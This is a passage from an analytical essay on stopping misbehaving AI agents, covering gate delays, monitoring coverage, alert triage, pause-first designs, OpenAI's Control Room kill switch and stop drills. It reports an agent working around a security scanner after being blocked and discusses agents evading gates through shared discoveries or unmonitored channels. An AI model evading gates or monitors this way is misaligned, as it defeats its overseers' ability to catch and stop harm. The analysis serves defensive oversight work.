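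However, a few failures don't show that a gate is one of those. For example, METR runs each task six times. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all six about 74% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts 99.4% of the time.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) work out the mathematics of repeated attempts at problems of mixed difficulty. If each attempt at a single problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ for a constant $\alpha$, because after many attempts mostly the very hard problems are left. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would reduce the share of unsolved problems only tenfold.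 A company with many gates should therefore expect a large group of agents to get past the weak ones almost at once while the strongest hold for much longer, so an average over all the gates would not describe either kind.

**Shared discoveries** let a large group of agents get around a gate much faster. Suppose getting around the gate requires four discoveries in sequence, and each takes an agent 10 hours on average. A single agent again needs 40 hours. If 100 agents work separately, each must make all four discoveries, and the first to finish takes about 7.4 hours on average. If they tell each other what they find, the group makes each discovery in 6 minutes on average and finishes in 24 minutes. In this example, stopping the agents from communicating would add about seven hours to the delay.

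### When the delay applies only once

Finding a way around a gate usually takes longer than reusing it. If the first agent searches for 40 hours and leaves a record that later agents can read, each later agent needs only the time to carry out the steps, perhaps 2 hours. The average over ten attempts is 5.8 hours, but that average would be misleading for planning a response because nine of the ten attempts take 2 hours.

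An enforced wait stays the same length however many times agents encounter it. Every deletion on Railway now waits 48 hours. If a gate's delay is the time an agent spends searching for a way past it, the company has to discover the first success and close that route before another agent uses it.

Repetition matters even when agents learn nothing from one another. Suppose a company runs 200 agent sessions a day, and in 0.1% of them the agent happens to find a way around the gate. The chance of at least one such session is 18% on any one day and 63% over five days. Most sessions never test the gate, so the company may go a while without trouble and overestimate how strong the gate is.

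### Why time horizons are not clock readings

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The length is given in hours and measures how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent needs. To estimate it, METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time.

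An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. If it works four times as fast as a person, it finishes those tasks in 4 hours. If getting around a gate takes a person 32 hours, the agent would fail more often than not, but when it succeeded it might take only 8 hours, so the gate doesn't give a company 32 hours of warning.

A horizon is evidence only about an agent's chance of success, and only on similar tasks. A researcher who helped develop the measure writes in a METR note (2026) that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The same note lists a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Assessing a gate also requires knowing about success rates far below 50%, since 100 agents with a 2% chance each are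 a serious threat. METR's fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't capture those low rates separately from rates near 50%.

Tasks that take people longer aren't always much harder for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. It rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If routes past a gate follow the same pattern, a gate that lengthens a person's route from 3 minutes to 30 may hardly lower an agent's chance of success.

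The original tasks also can't reliably measure the newest agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. AI models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

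The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

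### How engineers rate physical barriers

In the United States, the testing company UL rates safes by timing attacks on them. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools, and a TL-30 safe must withstand 30 minutes against a somewhat wider range of tools. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so a real burglary would take longer. UL has separate ratings for cutting torches. Each rating therefore gives the delay for a stated kind of attacker. In its slides, the National Nuclear Security Administration likewise tells designers to evaluate delay against the capabilities of the attacker they expect, using manufacturers' data, expert opinion, timed trials and barrier tests.

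A nuclear site has many barriers in a row, and engineers seldom have enough test data on any of them. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, write that budgets often limit tests at such sites to six or fewer repetitions, and that many tests have only one, two or three. Analysts traditionally estimate the total delay by adding up a single time for each of the attacker's tasks. One convention uses the average time minus 50% for a highly capable attacker, or plus 50% for a weak one.

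Rivera and colleagues object that adding up pessimistic times for each task gives a total that is too short. Suppose a route has four tasks that each take 15 to 45 minutes, with an average of 30. The shortest times add up to 60 minutes. But if the times vary independently and are most likely to be near the average, 99% of attempts take longer than about 92 minutes. The error grows as the route gets longer. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks, so two analysts can get different totals for the same attack.

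Their alternative uses Bayesian statistics to combine expert judgement with a few test results, and it gives a range of possible total times with the probability of each. *Risk-Informing Access Delay Timelines*, by Thompson, Brooks and Osborn, describes a later method that also estimates the chance that the attacker fails a task altogether, which can end the attack.

The objection to adding up pessimistic times is weaker for AI agents. A person who is quick at one barrier may be slow at the next, but a faster model is likely to be faster at every step. If all four tasks in the example speed up together, the 60-minute total is realistic.

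### What a timed test of a gate would measure

A comparable test for an AI agent would run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with a harmless stand-in for the real target. Testers would tell the agent to reach the target and time it from the start until the harm would have been complete, with and without the gate. The agent would need every tool and credential it has in normal use. For example, a test of Railway's dashboard alone would have recorded a 48-hour delay and missed the API.

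Testers would also have to vary the number of agents and whether the agents can share discoveries. After an agent gets past the gate, testers should repeat the run with the route already known to the agent, to measure how much of the delay remains. They should report the quickest runs as well as the average, because a response fast enough for the average run may be too slow for the quickest.

Many runs will end at the time limit without success, and testers can't discard them. If 20 agents each try for up to 8 hours and three succeed, after 2, 5 and 7 hours, the average of the successes is 4 hours and 40 minutes. But the 20 agents ran for a total of 150 hours and succeeded three times, so under the exponential assumption one agent would take an average of 50 hours to succeed.

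Even if all 20 agents fail, the gate may only briefly delay a large group of agents. The test would then have 160 agent-hours without a success. Under the same assumption, we could say with 95% confidence that one agent needs at least 53 hours on average to succeed. For 100 independent agents, the corresponding lower bound on the average time to the first success is only 32 minutes.

The result would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If attempts are independent, an agent needs five attempts at the March rate for an even chance of at least one success, but only two at the October rate. Success at getting round a gate may not follow the same trend, but a test from March would be a poor basis for a decision in October.

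It would be sensible to repeat the test for each new model before it gets access to the real systems. METR says one of its own evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Even if the model stays the same, a new credential or connection can immediately invalidate the result by giving the agent a faster route. When the model changes, an enforced wait should hold up better than a difficult search, provided the new model doesn't find a way around the wait.

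## How quickly can monitors and people notice trouble and decide to act?

Noticing trouble and deciding to act can take anywhere from minutes to days. Before anyone orders an agent to stop, a monitor has to examine the harmful step and raise an alarm, and something has to separate that alarm from false ones. Then a person has to work out what happened and decide what to do. If the monitor never examines a harmful step, that step doesn't trigger this process.

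### How much activity do monitors examine?

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an unusually close outside look at how OpenAI monitors its agents. For three weeks from 21 July, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had access to OpenAI's internal code and monitor settings. They also interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate *monitoring coverage*, the share of the agents' activity that a monitor examines.

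*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that an estimated 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic on the Responses API, a channel through which software sends requests to a model, was eligible for monitoring. This estimate covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and is substantially uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the estimate was 99.2% of internal traffic.

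The monitor can miss some of the traffic eligible for review. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article, reports that the same exercise found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the monitor missed a tenth of the eligible 99.2%, coverage was about 89%.

The effect of a gap in monitoring depends on where it is. In the four-step example from earlier, a company with a 5-minute response had a 0.97 probability of interruption. If its monitor has a separate 75% chance of examining each step, the probability falls only to 0.85, because a monitor that skips one step can still catch the next. If the monitor instead watches every step but for only 75% of the agents, the probability falls to 0.73. If an agent can choose an unmonitored channel, it falls to zero.

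OpenAI has expanded its misalignment monitoring since July, when the attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations that the monitors didn't cover. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers all internal Codex traffic, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. These are the company's own statements, and Rein and Kaufman assessed the system only as it stood on 21 July.

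### When a refused request is the alarm

A gate can raise an alarm as well as add delay. If an agent asks to send $50,000 to an unknown account and the gate blocks the request, the company has a record of the attempt before it has lost any money.

An alarm at this point is excellently timed because the agent hasn't yet started the slower route. In the four-step example, an agent that first tries the closed route and is refused still needs 120 minutes to cause the harm. The company with the 45-minute response had a 0.37 probability of interrupting the agent. If the company also follows up promptly on four in five such refusals, the probability rises to 0.87.

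An agent triggers this alarm only if it makes the forbidden request. It may avoid doing so because it already has information about the rule, or because it chooses a route without a gate. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request through a channel with no hold, so there was no refusal to notice.

Refusals of valid actions are a bigger problem in everyday use. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 gated requests a day and the gate refuses 2% of them. If the gate refuses one harmful attempt a month, that refusal is one of about 6,000. Following up every refusal, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours of work a day. A stricter gate makes this worse because refusing more valid actions makes each refusal weaker evidence of trouble.

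An agent's behavior after a refusal often reveals more than the refusal itself. If 5% of innocent agents keep looking for another way to get the same result, and every harmful agent does, an alarm for this behavior would go off about ten times a day. Following up on a day's alarms would take two and a half hours, and about one alarm in 300 would involve a harmful agent.

That works only while agents rarely keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. A newer model, trained for long tasks, often kept trying, and in one internal evaluation it spent an hour before it got past a restriction. If half of the innocent agents that were refused behaved like this, the company would be back to 100 alarms a day.

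It's also debatable whether to call such an agent innocent. In OpenAI's examples, the model was pursuing a task someone had given it, and its persistence was the problem. After a scanner blocked one attempt, the model wrote in its comments to the user that it was working around the scanner. A monitor would have had a clear reason to raise an alarm if it read those comments rather than only counting blocked attempts.

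### From a flag to a decision

Most monitors flag far more than people can read, so something has to do the sorting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a system that uses cheap checks first. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company sets two time limits:

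- The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after it surfaces concerning activity.
- If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

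The two limits are targets and don't show how the system performs. Even if everyone meets them, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause. The agent that pays a wrong account every ten minutes would send another $6,000 in that time. In the four-step example, a decision made an hour after the trouble surfaces is soon enough at the first two steps but too late at the last two.

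The first limit also starts only when the system flags the activity, which may be well after the harmful step. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* summarises OpenAI's updated account of the system, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). For internal Codex traffic and frontier training, an AI reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, the next one would come 15 minutes after a harmful step on average.

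I think the second limit would be more valuable than the first if someone were sure to be awake to apply it.

Under OpenAI's rule, people who are still unsure after 30 minutes have to pause the agent. This makes a pause the default and caps the combined time for assessment and decision. The manager in the payment example had no such limit. She took an hour to decide and could have taken three.

But the cap holds only if someone answers the page. By October, where paging was on, top-priority pages typically reached staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit. Only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour, according to Diario TI. Because of false alarms, OpenAI has limited paging for other traffic to working hours and switched it off for internal Codex traffic. The company is building a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical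 alert within 30 minutes.

Working hours make a large difference because agents also run when staff are away. If staff work from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, an alert just after 17:00 on Friday waits 64 hours, which is also Schwartau's figure for how long notification can take. If alerts are equally likely at any time of the week, 76% come outside working hours. The average wait over all alerts is then about 15 hours, so a gate that adds eight hours would often be too short.

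Sorting can also filter out real alarms. If three stages each pass on 95% of the real alarms that reach them, only 86% get to a person. OpenAI partly guards against this at the first stage by passing on a random 5% of the activity that the detectors classify as harmless. Diario TI notes that the company published no detection rates. In a live case in September, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but one success can't show how many cases the system misses.

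### How long does a person need to understand an alert?

Reading what an agent did can take longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes an experiment in which AI agents carried out an ordinary task and sometimes also a secret harmful one. Human reviewers spent an average of 103 minutes on each raw transcript, but their AUC (the chance of rating a random sabotage transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one) was only 0.65. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best AI monitor scored 0.87.

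The experiment used models from 2025, and its reviewers had no automated investigator to point them to the suspicious passages. A good summary could save most of the 103 minutes, but the reviewer would then depend on the summary being right, and checking it against the transcript would also take time.

Studies of drivers show that people can react before they fully understand the situation. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took a little under three seconds on average to take over from the automation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people short animated clips of a road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates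 of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

A driver may therefore be steering before he knows how fast the car beside him is moving. People at an AI company probably also react before they understand the situation, though the driving times can't be used to estimate how long they would take. If a log shows that someone opened an alert after three minutes, the company knows when that person reacted, but it also needs to know when they understood enough to make a sound decision.

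### What happens when alerts queue up?

Each alert also has to wait for the ones before it. Suppose one reviewer clears 4 alerts an hour on average and takes them in order of arrival. If alerts arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed, the average time from an alert's arrival until the reviewer has cleared it is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of alerts the reviewer can clear in an hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. The chance that an alert takes longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$.

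| Alerts arriving per hour | Average time to clear an alert | Share that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 3 | 1 hour | 61% |
| 3.8 | 5 hours | 90% |
| 3.9 | 10 hours | 95% |

The review takes 15 minutes on average in every row, and the rest of the time is waiting. Going from 3 alerts an hour to 3.8 increases the work by about a quarter but makes the average total time five times as long. The reviewer has less spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so a backlog lasts longer. At 4 alerts an hour or more, the average backlog grows without limit.

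A modest improvement can save hours when the reviewer is nearly overloaded. At 3.8 alerts an hour, the average time falls from 5 hours to just over 1 if a fifth of the alerts are removed as false alarms, or to 19 minutes if a second reviewer shares the queue. The same changes would save only minutes for a reviewer who gets one alert an hour.

A reviewer can also handle urgent alerts first. Suppose 3.8 alerts arrive each hour, 0.2 of them top-priority, and the reviewer drops everything else for those. Top-priority alerts then take 16 minutes on average, while the others take about 5 hours and 16 minutes instead of 5 hours. This is worthwhile if the system sorts alerts correctly, but a harmful act that it rates as moderate still waits with the false alarms.

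The formula underestimates delays during bursts of alerts. When many agents run into the same problem, their alerts arrive together, and 40 at once would take this reviewer ten hours. Grouping alerts that share a cause would help a lot.

OpenAI's early published numbers suggest a light review load. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the company's monitor analysed tens of millions of coding-agent sessions over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts for human review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, which would take only about 11 hours to read even at 103 minutes each. The count may be low because agents seldom misbehaved or because the monitor missed things, and the count alone doesn't show which. It also predates the summer's expansion,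 and by October false alarms were frequent enough to restrict paging.

### Are people too slow for any delay to help?

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that human intervention can't secure a critical system against a hostile AI, because the AI could do its damage before anyone moves. A processor core executes billions of instructions a second, while a person needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action. They conclude that the only controls that offer robust protection are ones that an AI can't bypass or tamper with and that don't depend on people reacting in real time.

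Their own design puts a rule-checking module between the AI and the equipment it controls. The module checks every command and replaces a forbidden one with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. Cryptography protects the module and its rules from alteration. They assume the AI has unlimited intelligence and aims to cause a catastrophe, so they don't rely on it being clumsy or well-meaning.

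If anything, 100 milliseconds understates how long people take to respond. The relevant human times in this section run from minutes to days, so a person can't interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

However, a faster processor doesn't always let an agent do harm sooner. An enforced wait, such as Railway's 48-hour hold, lasts just as long however fast the agent is. The objection is therefore much weaker where the agent has to wait for something it can't speed up, though it is decisive where the harm depends only on computation.

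The proposed alternative also relies on people to fill gaps in its rules. Wang and colleagues assume that humans can write a reasonable set of rules that, if fully enforced, would prevent harms that threaten society. Cryptography can stop an AI from altering a rule or skipping the check, but it can't add a rule that nobody thought of. If the rules allow fifty small payments, a perfectly protected module will approve all fifty. The framework therefore lets people update the rules, but they need time to notice that an update is necessary.

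### Pausing first and reviewing afterwards

Because people respond slowly, a better approach is to let software pause the agent and have people review the pause. Only the monitor and the stop mechanism then have to act before the harm is done. If the reviewer takes five hours, the company loses five hours of the agent's work, but the harm doesn't progress during that time.

OpenAI described a monitor of this type in July 2026. It follows the agent's full sequence of actions and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.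 This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew about the failures it replayed.

Some critical alerts in OpenAI's newer system also pause the affected work automatically. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor of a training run can trigger a stop that takes effect within 35 seconds.

False alarms now take up agents' time as well as reviewers' time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly pauses 1% of them. If a reviewer clears each pause after an hour, the company loses 10 hours of agent work a day. If pauses wait for office hours, with the 15-hour average from earlier, it loses 150 hours. Scale AI says that a monitor like the best one in its experiment would flag more than one in five harmless actions if it had to catch most sabotage. If one in five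 sessions were wrongly paused, that would be 200 a day, and a reviewer who clears four an hour would need 50 hours to restart them.

A company may be able to afford many false pauses. If a pause costs $100 and would prevent a $50,000 loss when the alarm is real, pausing saves money on average whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.2%. The company could therefore accept almost 500 false pauses for each correct one, but its staff might no longer look carefully by the 500th. If reviewers resumed harmful sessions as often as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved unsafe requests at a conventional prompt, more than half of the correct pauses would only delay the harm.

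A company can reduce the number of pauses by reserving them for irreversible actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for real-time controls depends on the stakes of an action, whether people can reverse it, and what the agent's design lets it do. It lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A company could hold those automatically after an alarm and let the agent keep drafting or searching while a reviewer reads the transcript. A false alarm would then delay one payment instead of a whole day's work. The monitor would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and an agent that keeps working during the review may find another way to cause the same harm.

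## Can an agent be stopped once the decision is made?

Different parts of an AI agent stop at different speeds. An agent consists of a model, a program that turns the model's output into actions, and the accounts and machines the program can use. A company may be able to cut off the model within seconds while a payment the agent scheduled an hour ago is still due to go out.

### What has to stop?

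A full stop involves four kinds of work:

- **Ending the model's output.** Without new output, the agent can't choose any further steps. This can be very fast if every request to the model goes through one service.
- **Revoking credentials.** These are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. If tokens last an hour, the agent's program may keep its access for up to an hour after the company closes its account.
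- **Cutting network access.** This is quick for one machine that the company controls, and slower if the agent works across several providers.
- **Finding copies and leftover processes.** The agent may have started other agents, set up scheduled tasks or sent instructions to an outside service. The company can't know in advance how long the search will take, because it doesn't know how many there are.

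Preventing a particular harm may not require all four. If a route depends on several things, removing any one of them closes it, so the fastest of those measures counts. But the company has to close every route, so the slowest route sets the total:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \max_r \, \min_{m \in M_r} t_m$$

Here $M_r$ is the set of measures that would each close route $r$ on their own, and $t_m$ is the time from the order until measure $m$ takes effect. The formula assumes the company starts all measures at once. If one employee carries them out one after another, the times add up.

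Suppose the manager in the payment example orders a stop at 13:30, and the remaining payments could come from three sources.

| Source of the remaining payments | Measures that would stop it | Stop time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which needs the model for each payment | End the model's output (35 seconds), cut the network (10 minutes) or revoke the token (20 minutes) | 35 seconds |
| A script that the agent wrote and started | Cut the network (10 minutes) or revoke the token (20 minutes) | 10 minutes |
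| Payments already scheduled at the bank | Ask the bank to cancel them (45 minutes) | 45 minutes |

The stop time is 45 minutes. Four more payments go out in that time, so the company loses $32,000 instead of the $28,000 with a five-minute stop. A faster arrangement with the bank would reduce the loss, but cutting off the model faster would not. If nobody checks for scheduled payments, all 50 go out.

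### How OpenAI's Control Room works

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central service for the first of these measures. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the service covers every research workload that uses a model's output, including agents in training and evaluation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room, which records the job and returns an identifier. The registration also links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
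2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with this identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised. If it is, the engine produces the output.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's code can still send requests, but Control Room denies authorisation and the engine refuses them.

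The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered this code a poor place for a critical protection because many teams write it and it changes often. The inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths.

One order covers all the models and engines that a job uses, according to the technology news site CIOL. If a hundred agents belong to one job, they all lose access to the model at once. Agents in other jobs carry on until someone stops those jobs too, so staff still have to work out which jobs are involved.

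OpenAI says it takes at most 35 seconds from receiving a stop order until "further progress is no longer possible", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The lag comes from a cache, which stores recent authorisations so that Control Room can cope with the volume of requests. An engine may therefore act on an authorisation that predates the stop order. Keeping authorisations for less time would shorten the lag but require more checks. An engine serving a busy job would need about 100 authorisations an hour if each lasted 35 seconds, and 3,600 if each lasted one second. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the lag to zero.

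For most purposes, 35 seconds is already short. If an alert and the decision to pause each take the full half hour that OpenAI allows, the stop adds about 1% to the total time. The lag matters more when the harm is nearly complete. Deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so an agent could delete a similar database after the order to stop but before it took effect.

Control Room is also *fail-closed*, meaning that if the engines can't get an authorisation, they refuse every request until the service returns. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own model along with everyone else's. CIOL reports that this already applied to frontier research workloads at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI expected to cover the remaining research within days.

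The drawback is that a technical fault also stops legitimate work. If Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time, the research that depends on it would lose almost nine hours a year. A company might accept that loss to avoid a worse failure, in which the stop mechanism breaks during an attack and the agents keep running.

### What the 35 seconds leave out

The clock starts when Control Room receives the order. Everything before that, from the harmful step to the decision, comes on top.

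ETV Bharat's sequence also leaves the job's code running after the stop. The code can't get new output from the model, but it may still hold instructions the model produced earlier. In the payment example, Control Room would address the first row of the table but not the script or the scheduled payments. It also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a file.

The mechanism also works only if the model runs on an engine that checks for authorisation. CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for engines that don't. The mechanism would not stop a copy of a model on somebody else's server. It also doesn't cover the ordinary ChatGPT and API services, for which OpenAI says it has other ways to take a model offline.

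The performance figures all come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results, no count of how often it has used Control Room and no figures on false alarms. An analyst could reasonably enter 35 seconds in an EASI calculation as the time needed to end a model's output, but would have no comparable figure for the probability of neutralisation, because nobody outside the company knows how often ending the output would be enough.

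### Can the agent repair the damage?

Stopping an agent does not undo the damage it has already done. In *AIR* (Agent Incident Response), Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate the cleanup with plain-language rules, each containing a trigger, a check and a remedy. For example, after an agent runs code, a rule may require a check for sensitive files in an unprotected folder. If the check finds one, the agent has to delete the copy, confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed, and end its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, which the paper calls eradication.

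Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Coding agents received 750 risky tasks, agents in a simulated home received 250, and agents using a web browser received 210. Many tasks led to no harm, because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough, so the results cover only the runs in which an incident occurred. People judged whether an incident had happened and whether the response had worked.

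AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents with the coding agents, all 143 in the simulated home, and 44 of 47 in the browser. The average times were short.

| Agent | Checking for an incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing a rule against repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Simulated home | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

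Checking and repair together took between 17 and 38 seconds, far less than a person would need to read the alert. However, the check begins only after the agent has completed a step, which is too late if that step does irreversible harm. This was usually the case with the coding agents. The paper treats the harm as irreversible in 18 of the 25 risk categories and reports no repairs for them. Those 18 categories produced 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR repaired all 122 incidents in the other seven.

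The new rules could still prevent a second incident, which matters when many agents do similar work. In the coding tests, the agent took almost 50 seconds to write a rule, and another agent could make the same mistake in the meantime.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though a system with a 3.5% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The checks made safe tasks take 40% longer in the browser and 44% longer in the simulated home. Xiao and colleagues suggest running checks in parallel on a smaller, faster model.

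A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also judges whether there was one and carries out the repair. This makes sense for honest mistakes, but it would be a poor defence against an agent trying to cause harm, which could report that all was well. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and they propose passing uncertain cases to a person. Their tests don't cover an agent that deliberately hides what it has done.

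AIR and Control Room also conflict in one respect. An agent needs its model to repair the damage, so a Control Room order sent during that work would leave the repair half finished. A company that doesn't trust the agent should probably cut it off first and do the repairs with separate software that has its own credentials. This takes longer but prevents the agent from interfering.

### Who may order a stop?

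A fast stop mechanism saves little time if nobody is sure who should use it. In the September case at OpenAI, a reviewer responded to an alert within minutes, but the training run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, CIOL reports. That is five times the half hour that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. The company attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically. Reducing a 35-second stop time to zero would shorten such a delay by less than half a percent.

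The rule for who may order a stop can matter as much as who is on duty. Suppose three employees are on call, and their times to answer a page are independent and exponentially distributed, with an average of 15 minutes each. If any of them may order a stop, the average wait is 5 minutes. If only one particular employee may order it, the average wait is 15 minutes. If all three have to agree, it takes an average of 27.5 minutes just to reach them all.

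Letting anyone stop an agent will produce more mistaken stops, but these are often worth accepting, as false pauses are. A company can be stricter about who may restart the agent, since a delay in restarting doesn't give it more time to do harm. Mistaken stops are harder to accept when the agent runs something people depend on, such as a hospital's scheduling system, because stopping it may hurt someone.

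OpenAI seems to have moved some of the authority to stop an agent to software. On 2 September it told 31 members of Congress that a person decides what happens after an automated alert, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. By November, serious alerts could trigger a stop automatically. This removes the wait for a person, provided that staff know which alerts trigger one. Otherwise the September confusion could happen again.

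Many companies don't control the model their agents use. Alex Goryachev points out that such a company can shut down only its own integration, and recommends settling the supplier's responsibilities before signing a contract. The company can revoke its own keys immediately, but it may need the model's developer to stop its output, a cloud provider to disconnect a machine and a bank to cancel a payment. Each supplier has its own support queue. PocketOS's founder reached his hosting company's chief executive within ten minutes, but few customers could expect the same.

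Under the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, AI companies would always have to be able to turn their models off, slow them down or suspend them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Congress had not passed the bill as of August. Slowing an agent down gives responders more time to act. But if a law set no time limit, a company could meet its requirements with a shutdown procedure that takes two days.

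### Rehearsing a stop

A company can find out how long a stop takes only by carrying one out. In a drill, it would measure the time between ordering a harmless test agent to stop and closing every route through which the agent could act. Testers should check that the agent's old token no longer works, that its machine can't reach the network and that nothing it scheduled still runs, rather than rely on a "stopped" status on a dashboard.

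A company could also plant a few harmless leftover processes and see whether staff find them. Suppose staff find each one with a probability of 0.8. If a real agent left three behind and the searches were independent, staff would have only a 51% chance of finding them all. A company that measured only how quickly it could cut off the model would miss this problem.

Drills give weak evidence that a stop procedure works until a company has run many of them. After 20 successes in a row, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the procedure works at least 86% of the time. To claim 95% reliability with the same confidence, it would need 59 successes without a failure. These figures assume that the drills resemble real incidents. An announced drill on a weekday morning mostly tests whether the software works, so some drills should take place at night, without the usual manager, or with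 a supplier unreachable.

Even a few drills can reveal simple problems. Before September, a single drill might have settled whether a monitor should stop a training run by itself.

### When gates slow down the responders

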